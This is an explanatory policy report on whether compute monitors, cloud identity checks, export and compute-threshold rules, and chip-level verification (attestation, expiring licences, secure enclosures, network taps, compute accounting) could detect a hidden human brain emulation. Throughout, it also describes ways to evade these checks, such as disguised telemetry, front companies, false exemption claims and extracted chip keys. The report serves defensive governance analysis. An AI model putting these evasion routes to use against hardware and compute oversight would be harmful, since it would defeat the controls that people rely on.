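Even if a monitor correctly identified a job as a human-scale brain simulation, it couldn't show whose brain the program was simulating, or whether the brain was anyone's. A simulator takes a description of neurons and connections as its input, so the same program can run a mouse cortex, a statistical network with as many neurons as a human brain, or the wiring of one individual. The number of neurons doesn't identify the species either, since elephants have an estimated 257 billion, about three times as many as people.

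Shuffling which neurons a person's synapses reach within each small region would not change the number of neurons or synapses, or the computer memory they occupy. If firing rates also stayed similar, power draw and traffic would barely change. But the person's memories would probably be gone, because neuroscientists think that memories depend on which neurons connect to which. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) points out that even mistakes in mapping the synapses could erase or distort memories.

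### Random synapses can come from a seed

CerebroSim saves memory by regenerating its random synapses during the run. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces numbers that look random but depend entirely on a starting value called the seed.

When a neuron fires, the program calculates a seed from the neuron's number, the group of connections involved and a few other values, including one seed used for the whole run. The generator turns this seed into the neuron's synapses, with their targets, strengths and delays. This produces the same synapses each time the neuron fires.

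Feng and colleagues measured the savings on 144 nodes, using a model of 0.78% of the brain's regions. Leaving empty entries out of the index reduced memory use to 65.0% of the baseline. Regenerating the synapses as well reduced it to 21.8%. In their notation, the memory that process *i* needs falls from the order of

αᵢN + Eᵢ to αᵢN.

Here N is the number of neurons in the whole model, αᵢ is the share of them with at least one target on that process, and Eᵢ is the number of synapses the process would otherwise store.

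A person's wiring, which can't be generated from a seed, would take about three times as much memory in CerebroSim as a random network of the same size, if the ratio from this small test (65.0% against 21.8%) holds. This is an extrapolation, because nobody has a person's wiring to load.

Storing numbers less precisely would save only part of that memory. Linssen and Koene note that some models use 8 bits per value, or fewer. In the earlier example of 10¹⁴ synapses at 8 bytes each, cutting each synapse's 4-byte state to one byte would save 300 of the 800 terabytes. The other 4 bytes record where the connection goes, and an emulation needs them.

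A monitor couldn't use the threefold difference without the job's neuron and synapse counts. A job that filled 800 terabytes might hold one person's wiring or a larger random network. Most existing simulators also store their random synapses in full, according to Feng and colleagues.

Regeneration could also cause a monitor that counts matrix operations to mistake the job for AI, because CerebroSim's generator uses the processors' matrix units, the kind of hardware that AI programs rely on.

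The method works only if synapses never change, since the seed always produces the original ones. CerebroSim's synapses are fixed, so its model can't learn. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they judged the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters across the whole brain. They built the model to study brain disorders, starting with a comparison of epileptic and normal activity at rest. Random background signals replace outside input.

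### Signs that might separate a person from a research model

An emulated person might differ from a model like this in four ways that an observer could detect without reading the data: its wiring would be loaded from storage, its synapses would change, information would flow in and out continuously, and it would run for a long time with regular saves. All four are guesses about future emulations, and ordinary workloads can produce each of them.

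**Wiring from storage.** An emulation would have to load its wiring, 800 terabytes in the example, before it could start. At an assumed 1 terabyte a second, this takes about 13 minutes, and a cloud provider could see it on its storage and network meters. AI services also load large files when they start, as does a stored random network when someone restarts it. But an AI service usually sends the same parameters to many machines, while each machine in an emulation needs a different part of the wiring. A storage provider could check for this difference by counting how often it served the same blocks of data, even if the customer had encrypted them.

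Sandia's SpiNNaker2 system has no storage of its own, according to Blocks and Files' *Sandia turns on brain-like storage-free supercomputer* (2025), so its data has to arrive from outside. An operator could spread the loading over days to make it less noticeable.

Making the map would leave much more evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at the necessary resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over two million times the size of the wiring in the example. But someone who stole the finished map wouldn't need to handle the images.

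**Changing synapses.** In one common learning rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. An emulation that uses this rule has to write to memory as well as read from it. If neurons fired once a second and each spike rewrote the 4-byte state of every synapse it reached, the emulation in the example would write 400 terabytes a second in addition to reading 800.

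Only detailed readings from the chip could show whether a job is rewriting its synapses, and the nine GPU readings used to detect AI training don't distinguish memory reads from writes. Rewriting also wouldn't show that the job is emulating a person, because AI training constantly rewrites its parameters and neuroscientists simulate learning to study it. Someone could run a person's emulation without any learning, so fixed synapses wouldn't rule one out.

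**Continuous input and output.** An emulated person would probably need something to see, hear and act on. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that one argument for giving an emulation a real or simulated body is that brains function poorly without sensation or movement. If the body were a robot, or if the emulation talked to people outside, a provider's network meter would record a steady stream of data. Video calls, online games and AI systems that control robots produce similar streams. Neuroscientists also connect models of worms and young zebrafish to simulated bodies. If the virtual world ran on the same cluster as the brain, almost no data would need to pass through the meter.

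**Long runs with saved states.** Linssen and Koene imagine companies that host emulations and offer different levels of backup, so that a person could resume from a recent copy if a data centre failed. The size of each save might be more informative than the fact that it happened. A simple model with fixed synapses might save only 4 bytes per neuron, or about 0.3 terabytes in total. If the synapses changed, it would also have to save 4 bytes for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 400 terabytes.

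A storage provider could see the size and timing of the saves, but AI training and climate models also run for weeks and save their progress. A program that saved only recent changes would write much less data, and someone who wanted an hour's work from an emulated person could start from the same copy every time and save nothing.

A job with all four signs would deserve more attention than a job with one. But it could still be an emulation of a monkey, built from that monkey's own wiring and given a simulated body, or an emulation of a person who had agreed to it.

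### Suspicion as grounds for an inspection

Monitoring might only have to give an inspector good reason to visit, just as police can search a house without first proving a crime. A very large job that matched no declared purpose and showed several of the signs would be enough. The operator could then explain the job, and an inspector with access to the program could check the explanation.

Access would make some questions much easier. If an operator claimed to be running a statistical network like CerebroSim's, the inspector could ask for the rule and the seed, recreate a sample of the synapses and compare them with the ones in the program. Nobody appears to have tried this, but a match across a large enough sample would be strong evidence that the wiring wasn't copied from anyone's brain. A mismatch wouldn't prove that it came from a person, since it might come from an animal or from a random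 network that had learned. The inspector would still have to trace the file to its source, find out whose brain it described and ask whether that person had consented.

Testing the emulation itself would be harder. Linssen and Koene, of the Carboncopies Foundation, propose a battery of tests that compares an emulation with the original person. The tests range from statistics on how neurons fire to standard tests of memory, language and planning, and could include questions about personal memories. The emulation should also share the person's weaknesses, such as dyslexia. They write that even a comprehensive battery is "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for judging how faithful an emulation is.

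The tests are meant to help people choose how detailed an emulation should be. An inspector would face problems that those people would not. The inspector might have no records of the original person to compare with. Linssen and Koene expect an uploaded person's personality and goals to shift, which they see as a reason to test straight after the upload, but an inspector might arrive years later. Most of the tests also require running the emulation, which the law would forbid without the person's consent.

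An inspection could also violate the person's privacy. Linssen and Koene warn that outsiders could read an emulation's memories and mental states fairly easily, because all of its neural activity would be accessible. They also say that scientists can't yet decode spikes in general, so this danger lies in the future. An inspector who copied the model as evidence would have another copy of the person.

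Neuroscience laboratories would receive many of the visits, since their simulations look most like an emulation. The laboratories could reduce the burden by declaring large simulations in advance, which would also leave inspectors with fewer unexplained jobs to investigate.

Treating suspicion as grounds for a search makes false alarms easier to tolerate, but it doesn't help with emulations that never look suspicious. If a learned approximation looked like an ordinary AI service, inspectors would have no reason from monitoring alone to search it. They would need another kind of lead, such as an employee's report or evidence that someone had stolen a brain map.

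## Would customer checks and reporting thresholds pick out an emulation?

Customer checks and reporting thresholds could give inspectors a lead even if an emulation looked like an ordinary AI service, because neither depends on recognising the program. A customer check establishes who is renting a machine, and a reporting threshold requires someone to tell the authorities about any computation or computer above a certain size.

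Existing rules cover AI and chip exports, and most of their thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train an AI model. An emulation could run for decades without triggering one. Thresholds based on the amount of hardware would catch a human-scale emulation more reliably, but they would also catch many AI jobs.

The legal limits and chip specifications below are published figures. The running times are extrapolated from estimates of what an emulation would need, except for CerebroSim, whose speed its developers measured.

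### What providers could do with their records

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. They propose four roles:

- As securers, providers protect customers' models and data from theft. A brain map would need the same protection.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used which machines and when.
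- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether the work on the machines matches what customers have reported.
- As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

Providers already keep many of the needed records for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the details private and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

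For emulations, old records might be more useful than live monitoring. Suppose an employee reveals that a company ran somebody's emulation last spring. Investigators could ask every provider which customers had enough memory to emulate a human brain at the time, even if nobody suspected those jobs when they ran. This would work only if providers had kept the records, which Heim and colleagues propose requiring by law.

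Heim and colleagues sketch a verification process that relies partly on customers' declarations. A provider would first list the hardware configurations big enough to train an advanced AI model. It would then collect example workloads on those configurations and use them to set technical thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who want a listed configuration would have to pass an identity check and declare what they will use it for. The provider would test the declaration with the classifier and investigate further when the result is uncertain.

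A version for emulations would list configurations with enough memory to hold a human brain's synapses. Providers would have no examples of emulations to collect, but customers' declarations could still help, since a provider would only have to check whether a job fits its description. If a job kept 800 terabytes of data in memory for a month, the customer would have trouble explaining it as film rendering but could easily explain it as a statistical brain model, which would fit the readings.

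Enforcement has a similar weakness. Providers can readily cut off an account, but Heim and colleagues judge that a provider can't block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Without that access, it also couldn't keep a particular person's emulation off its machines.

### Customer checks in US law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners to report very large computing clusters. Cloud providers were to identify foreign customers who trained advanced AI models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

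In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud part. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced the proposal in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024), the rule would require American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and of their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them.

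Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal covers services on which customers can run software they choose. A foreign customer who rented machines for an emulation would therefore have to pass the identity check. The separate duty to report the training of a "large AI model" wouldn't apply to running an emulation, and an American customer would face neither requirement.

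The rule may never take effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, describes it as not yet final, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump also rescinded one of the two executive orders behind the rule.

In November 2026 BIS released a rule with a different aim. US law had barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips.

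The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

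The limit applies to almost any use of the chips, so an emulation would count towards it just as AI training does. The only exempt use is commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, and anyone relying on the exemption must report it to BIS. Someone hiding an emulation might falsely claim this exemption. Many recommender systems look up scattered entries in very large tables, so their memory use may resemble a brain simulation's more closely than AI training's does.

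The rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November as the expected publication date, but Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's summary of 3 December still describes publication as upcoming.

BIS may also lack the power to impose all of it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, and had supported a bill to change the law. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It had not become law by early December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual military funding bill (The Standard,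 *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

The November rule would do little to find emulations directly, because it doesn't cover customers from most of the world. But it shows that a government can regulate rented computing without first working out what the computing is for.

### Laws that count training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider then has to notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also measure training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

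A court might conceivably treat an emulation as AI. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. An emulation holding a conversation arguably meets that definition. California's law fits less well, because it covers models that developers have trained on a broad data set, whereas an emulation is built from measurements of one brain.

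Even if an emulation qualified as an AI model, running it would not bring it closer to the threshold, because these laws count only the operations used to make a model. A chatbot's total, for example, doesn't grow as it answers questions.

A regulator could reasonably count preparing an emulation as training if a laboratory used gradient descent to fit the emulation's parameters to brain recordings. The EU Act's introductory text also counts computation used to generate synthetic data toward the training total. A developer who ran a detailed emulation to produce training data for an approximation that needs less computation might therefore have to count the emulation's operations.

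The EU AI Act would probably not cover someone running an emulation in secret. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to those who put them on the EU market, and it exempts models that exist solely for scientific research.

An abandoned American rule had a similar gap. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the rule, which the Biden administration announced in January 2025. It would have required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights (learned parameters) of certain AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A brain map is a little like a file of weights, because anyone with it and suitable software can run the model. But a map comes from scanning rather than training, so a thief could have sent one abroad without breaking the rule. The US government never enforced the 2025 rule, and the November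 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

### How long a run would take to reach a threshold

Lawmakers could close this gap by counting the operations used to run a model as well as those used to train it. The table shows how long different runs would take to reach the two thresholds. The emulations all run in real time, at the rates estimated earlier for different levels of detail. The CerebroSim row uses the measured speed of the program, whose real-time factor is unknown.

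| Run | FLOP/s | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple event-driven emulation | 10¹⁵ | 317 years | 3,170 years |
| CerebroSim, measured | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 13 years | 130 years |
| Spiking network, low estimate | 10¹⁸ | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Human-scale estimate, 2025 survey | 10¹⁹ | 12 days | 116 days |
| Detailed electrophysiology | 10²² | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Metabolism | 10²⁵ | 1 second | 10 seconds |

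The simplest emulation could run for a human lifetime without reaching either threshold, while a detailed one would pass both on its first day. A legislator would have to set a threshold without knowing which kind of emulation to expect.

A threshold on total operations limits how much experience an emulation can have before someone must report it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP for each second of brain time, 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for about 12 days of experience, whether the computation takes an hour or a century. That is a long delay if the law is meant to protect people from being copied at all.

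The result also depends on how the provider counts compute. Heim and colleagues describe two methods. The empirical method uses hardware measurements, such as how busy each chip is. The theoretical method multiplies the hardware's peak speed by the rental time and an assumed average utilisation, the share of peak speed that a typical job achieves.

The two methods can give very different answers for a brain emulation. In the example of 10¹⁴ synapses at 8 bytes each, the emulation performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s but needs the memory of 10,000 H100 accelerators. Those chips have a combined peak speed of almost 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Heim and colleagues use a utilisation of 34% in an example about AI training. At that utilisation, the theoretical method would put the emulation past 10²⁵ FLOP after 34 days, although the emulation would take 317 years to perform that many operations.

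CerebroSim would take 13 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at its measured speed, but 52 days if its computation were counted at its nodes' peak speed.

The less accurate method is more useful here because it counts chips that mainly hold data toward the customer's total. But it would treat everyone who rented 10,000 H100s for a month the same way, including companies that run chatbots. The total also keeps growing for as long as a service runs, so any large service would eventually pass the threshold. A regulator can add up the operations when training ends, but a rule for continuous workloads would have to specify a period, such as a month. A limit on operations per month is a limit on average speed, which is close to a limit on the size of the machine.

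### Limits on the size of the machine

Several rules and proposals already base their thresholds on hardware instead of the computations it runs. The 2023 order required owners to report clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast internal networks.

The November 2026 rule sets its limit at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

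In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international agreement with a far lower limit. Rahman and Tajdari describe the agreement as monitoring, restricting or banning AI training above certain thresholds while allowing inference. It would separately require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility.

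The next table converts the three limits into H100s, using the chip's 16-bit speed and its 80 gigabytes of memory. The last column compares that memory with the 800 terabytes needed for the synapses in the example.

| Limit | H100s | Their memory | Compared with 800 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, rescinded | about 101,000 | 8,100 TB | about ten times as much |
| US rule of November 2026 | about 750 | 60 TB | 7.5% |
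| Scher and colleagues' proposal | 16 | 1.3 TB | 0.16% |

The emulation in the example would have fallen below the 2023 limit, since it needs only a tenth as many H100s. Even the roadmap's spiking network, which needs 100,000 H100s to store 8 petabytes, would have fallen slightly below it. The other two limits are low enough to cover any emulation that holds a human brain's synapses in H100 memory. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, such an emulation would have to run in a monitored facility, but their limits on training wouldn't forbid it.

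Limits based on arithmetic are an indirect way to find a workload that mainly needs memory. By NVIDIA's figure for its low-precision format, about 60 Rubin GPUs would reach the November limit, and together they have only 17 terabytes of memory. A machine built from neuromorphic chips or ordinary processors could hold a whole-brain emulation in memory and fall far below the limit. The November rule also doesn't count chips below a certain performance.

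For a program that runs continuously and needs memory more than arithmetic, a better measure would be how much memory a customer has on connected machines, and for how long. A rule might cover anyone who holds 400 terabytes for more than a day. That is the memory of 5,000 H100s or about 1,400 Rubin GPUs, enough to store 10¹⁴ synapses at 4 bytes each. A provider could calculate a customer's total from its invoices, since it knows how much memory each machine has. The measure would also work for ordinary processors, and it doesn't depend on how often the simulated neurons fire.

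Lawmakers have limited memory bandwidth before, but not memory capacity. In January 2026 BIS (2026) eased its policy on exporting chips to China, but only for those with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a processing score below 21,000. Those limits apply to each chip, regardless of how many a customer connects together. The November rule does add chips together, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that it counts both direct and indirect access across digitally linked facilities. A new rule could combine the two approaches by limiting the total memory of connected chips.

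A reporting threshold of 400 terabytes of memory would also cover large AI services, and more of them as memory gets cheaper. It could miss an emulation, since compressing a person's wiring might bring it under the limit, and someone willing to run it very slowly could keep part of it on disks. Choosing the number would also be difficult. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists defining chip and cluster specifications as an open problem even for AI training, which has many real examples to study.

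### What identity checks add, and where they stop

A memory rule would produce a list of customers, most of them running AI. Identity checks make the list useful by giving investigators someone to question. They also let a provider notice that several accounts belong to the same owner. A law on emulation could also require anyone above the memory limit to say whether they are running a brain model and, if so, whose. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, under which a provider would withhold large machines until a developer proved that it had notified the government. Evidence of consent could be part of the same paperwork.

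A customer can lie in a declaration, but if an investigator later found an emulation on machines rented for weather modelling, the declaration would make it harder for the customer to claim an innocent mistake. This deters customers with something to lose, such as established companies, more than those who plan to disappear.

Front companies are a harder problem, because someone can set up a company with real papers and a bank account, then rent machines in its name. Banks respond to risky customers with "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the people behind a company. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do the same for the few customers who rent machines at the largest scale. The American rules take a similar approach. The 2024 proposal would make providers verify beneficial owners, and under the November 2026 rule, exporters are expected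 to keep records of whether a data centre's customers have owners in the restricted countries.

Knowing a customer's identity helps only if it indicates how risky the customer is. Export officials have a list of restricted countries and banks have lists of people under sanctions, but no comparable list exists of people likely to run an emulation without consent. A respected AI company or hospital could pass every identity check and still run one without consent.

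Some providers will also not want to cooperate. Heim and colleagues warn that data centre owners that also develop AI, or have close financial ties to a developer, have strong reasons to help hide a violation. They suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, a registry of chip sales and perhaps licences for providers. They also expect strict rules in one country to push customers towards countries with weaker ones. The growth in chip imports to Southeast Asia suggests this can happen quickly.

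Governments can put pressure on such providers through their chip suppliers. Under the November rule, if a foreign data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping the chips. In January 2026, BIS attached similar conditions to sales of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that exporters must describe the buyer's customer checks and list any intended remote users in certain countries.

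This pressure works only on providers that still need American chips. It would have little effect on a state laboratory that uses domestic processors. A company that already owns 10,000 H100s could run the emulation in the example without renting or importing anything, so no customer check would apply.

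## What could chips and data centres prove about what they run?

A company that owns its machines has no cloud provider to check its identity or count the computing hours it uses. Evidence about what it runs would have to come from functions built into the chips, devices attached to them, or inspectors who repeat some of the work. Researchers have proposed all three for verifying agreements on AI. Applying them to emulations is extrapolation, as are the calculations below, which reuse the earlier example of 10¹⁴ synapses held in the memory of 10,000 H100 accelerators.

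### Approving known programs instead of recognising forbidden ones

A classifier needs examples of the workload it is meant to detect, and no human brain emulation exists to provide them. An inspector could avoid this problem by demanding proof that a chip ran only programs on an approved list. An emulation wouldn't be on the list, so the proof would rule it out even if its power draw, memory use and traffic were disguised to look like another workload's.

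An approved list burdens people running harmless programs too, because someone has to review every program before it runs, whereas with a classifier, investigators look only at the jobs it flags. The proof is only as reliable as the security of the chip that produces it, and it covers only the chips that inspectors know about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared jobs ran as declared, that those jobs obey the rules, that known data centres ran nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A violator will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so even perfect proof of what declared chips ran does little to prevent violations if someone can assemble 10,000 undeclared ones.

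*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the literature and rates 20 mechanisms for readiness. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings in the table are one researcher's judgements, except for the entry on network taps, which comes from Baker and colleagues.

| Mechanism | What it would establish | Readiness |
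|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on site | Deployable now |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software, R&D for tamper-resistant versions |
| Operation counts made on the chip | How much arithmetic a chip did | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of code | Which program a chip ran, and on what data | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | That an unlicensed chip can do little work | Requires R&D |
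| Programmable secure enclosure (FlexHEG) | What a chip ran, stored and sent | Requires R&D |
| Network taps | What machines sent one another | Analysis of the data unsolved |
| Re-running declared work | That the declared work took place | Requires R&D (rated for AI training) |

### Where the chips are

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded challenge from a server at a known position. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

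The chip signs its answer with a secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies that key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could sign answers from somewhere else. The paper's low-tech alternative is to send inspectors to count chips and install cameras. Governments could start this immediately if owners let the inspectors in.

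Location checks would mainly narrow the search for emulations. If ten thousand H100s stopped responding to checks, or responded from a region with no declared data centre, that would justify a visit. But a check that places a chip within a 300-kilometre radius can leave many data centres to search, and confirming that a chip is where it should be would not show what it is running.

### Readings that the owner can't forge

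The telemetry classifiers described earlier depend on untampered readings. Rahman and Tajdari write that if the owner controls the machines, the hardware must ensure that the owner can't switch off or alter the readings, or send the monitor fake ones. A chip could do part of this by signing each reading with a secret key, so that any later change could be detected. The signature would have to come from protected hardware, because a chip that signed whatever its software reported would also sign fake readings.

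Even with untampered readings, a classifier would still need to know what an emulation looks like, though more detailed counts might help. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and the data it exchanges with other chips. A low ratio of arithmetic operations to memory accesses would fit a brain model, but it would also fit graph analytics. NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering because owners can reach them through the firmware.

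Most metering proposals count only arithmetic, which is a poor way to detect emulations. The emulation in the example does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s across 10,000 chips, so each chip does arithmetic at one ten-thousandth of its nominal speed. A meter designed to detect AI training would show the chips as almost idle.

### Proving which program ran

Secure boot is the usual starting point for attestation. When a chip starts, permanent code in the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before loading it, and each layer of software then checks the next. The H100 has secure boot and keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. These features establish which system software is in control, but reveal little about the job a customer then loads.

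Baker and colleagues propose extending the chain to the job itself through "workload certificates". The owner declares the code and says where in memory the model and the data will be. The system software checks this against what the chip does, then signs a certificate. To stop owners from deleting certificates they don't want seen, the chip could store a count of them that can only increase. Programmers have released a limited version of these certificates, but Baker and colleagues say that identifying weights and data that an owner has deliberately obscured remains difficult.

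A list of approved programs wouldn't be enough to rule out emulations, because the same simulator can run a random network or a person's wiring. Software for AI inference will also run whatever weights it receives, including a learned approximation of somebody's brain. The list would have to cover data files as well as programs. It could identify each file by its hash, a short number computed from the file's contents that changes if they do.

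This could work well for an AI service. If the list includes both the inference program and the model's weights, only users' requests vary, and those requests can't turn a chatbot into an emulation. Reviewers would still have to check that the program has no hidden way of running its input as another program.

They would also have to decide which weights to approve. A certificate could show that a model came from particular code and training data, and a model copied from a person's brain would have no such history. But if someone trained an approximation on an emulation's output, the approximation's certificate would be genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers who use synthetic data could provide the program that generated it. Here that program would be the emulation, so a careful reviewer might find it from evidence about where the data came from, without needing to recognise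 a brain model from its power draw.

Large jobs would also be difficult to verify. Ansari describes NVIDIA's confidential computing, which supports this kind of attestation, as limited to one GPU at a time. That description relies on older work, and NVIDIA has since announced the feature for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, CRN Asia reported. An emulation that needed 2,800 of those GPUs would fill 39 racks, so verifying it would require combining certificates from all of them.

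### Licences that expire

Chips could also require a signed licence that the owner has to renew. Under one RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU without a current licence would drop to 1% of its computing performance. Baker and colleagues would make renewal depend on the owner's workload certificates. A hidden data centre would soon become useless for AI, because it couldn't renew its licences without revealing what it ran.

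The restricted chip might still be useful for an emulation. At 1% of their nominal speed, 10,000 H100s could do about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a hundred times what the emulation in the example needs. If the restriction also slowed memory to 1%, the chips could read 335 terabytes a second. The emulation needs 800 to run in real time, so it would run about 2.4 times slower than that. A licence meant to stop emulations would have to shut the chip down completely or cut off most of its memory. One design in Ansari's survey would shut it down completely, using thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential circuitry.

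### Secure enclosures and network taps

FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", puts a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world. Both sit in a secure enclosure. If someone breaks in, the enclosure wipes its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. The second processor can inspect data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, and an authority can update the rules it applies.

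Scher and Thiergart suggest saving snapshots of the chip's memory and comparing them with the declared job. This would be one of the most direct tests for a hidden emulation. If a chip was supposed to hold a language model, most of its memory should match the declared weights. A table of synapses would not match, so the inspector could detect the discrepancy without knowing what such a table looks like.

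In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of this in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Ansari rated it in April 2026 as still lacking a working prototype. Nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through a second processor.

A network tap is a simpler device that copies some of the data passing between machines. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only random samples. Links between chips in the same server are about ten times faster and often proprietary, which makes them much harder to tap.

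A network tap could help identify an emulation because, unlike an ordinary traffic meter, it records the contents of messages. An emulation's spike messages are lists of neuron numbers, whereas AI chips mostly exchange large blocks of decimal values. An inspector could check whether samples of the recorded traffic fit the declared program, although nobody yet knows how to prove from samples that a cluster ran nothing else. Encrypted execution would hide a job's contents from a tap, but not its power draw or traffic.

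Other proposals would restrict traffic instead of inspecting it. Scher and Thiergart favour grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. Text from a language model would fit through the slow links, but the data that chips exchange during training would not. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of 1 gigabyte a second. If that limit applied to each chip, the example emulation with its neurons scattered at random would exceed it about 75 times over. With the careful layout described earlier, each chip would stay under the limit, sending about 0.7 gigabytes a second.

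### Repeating part of the declared work

An inspector can test a declaration by rerunning some of the work. For AI inference, the owner would keep records of requests and answers. The inspector would pick some requests at random, run them through the declared model and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. To protect trade secrets, the rerun would take place on a small cluster that both sides trust. The inspector would supply and operate the chips, and the owner would control what information left the room.

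Matching answers don't quite prove that the work took place. Baker and colleagues list several ways to cheat:

- An owner could submit the same request many times after computing it once.
- The declared code could contain calculations that the owner never actually ran.
- A smaller model might predict the declared model's answers at a fraction of the cost.

Inspectors could limit duplicates and ask for intermediate results as well as answers. Baker and colleagues think the unused calculations are the hardest of these tricks to catch.

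Re-running would also work for many scientific simulations. The owner saves the state at intervals, and the inspector picks one saved state, runs the simulation from there to the next, and compares the result with the owner's. A laboratory could use this to show that a program it had declared as a statistical brain model really was one. But a human-scale brain model needs thousands of chips just to load, while one request to a chatbot needs only a few. Re-running one machine's share of the neurons might take less computing, if the laboratory had recorded the spikes arriving from all the others, but nobody appears to have tried this.

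### How much unexplained capacity would hold an emulation?

Re-running the declared work shows that it was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting to check for other work, as do Baker and colleagues. The inspector adds up the chip-hours that the verified work needed, subtracts them from the total available, and checks whether the remainder would be enough for a violation.

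Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and declares that it runs only AI inference. It has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The inspector divides the declared work into pieces that took equal chip-time and re-runs 300 of them, chosen at random. If all 300 match, the inspector can be 95% confident that the owner invented less than 1% of the declared work.

Suppose also that the declared work adds up to 90% of the total, or 64.8 million chip-hours. That leaves 7.2 million unexplained, plus up to 0.65 million for work that might be invented:

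7.2 million + 0.65 million = 7.85 million chip-hours.

This equals about 10,900 chips running for 720 hours. The emulation in the example needs 10,000, so it could run all month in a data centre that had accounted for nine-tenths of its capacity.

The table shows how long the emulation could run in real time, leaving out the allowance for invented work. Better accounting would shorten that time.

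| Unexplained share of capacity | Chip-hours | Possible running time in the month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 million | 30 days |
| 1% | 720,000 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 72,000 | 7 hours |
| 0.01% | 7,200 | 43 minutes |

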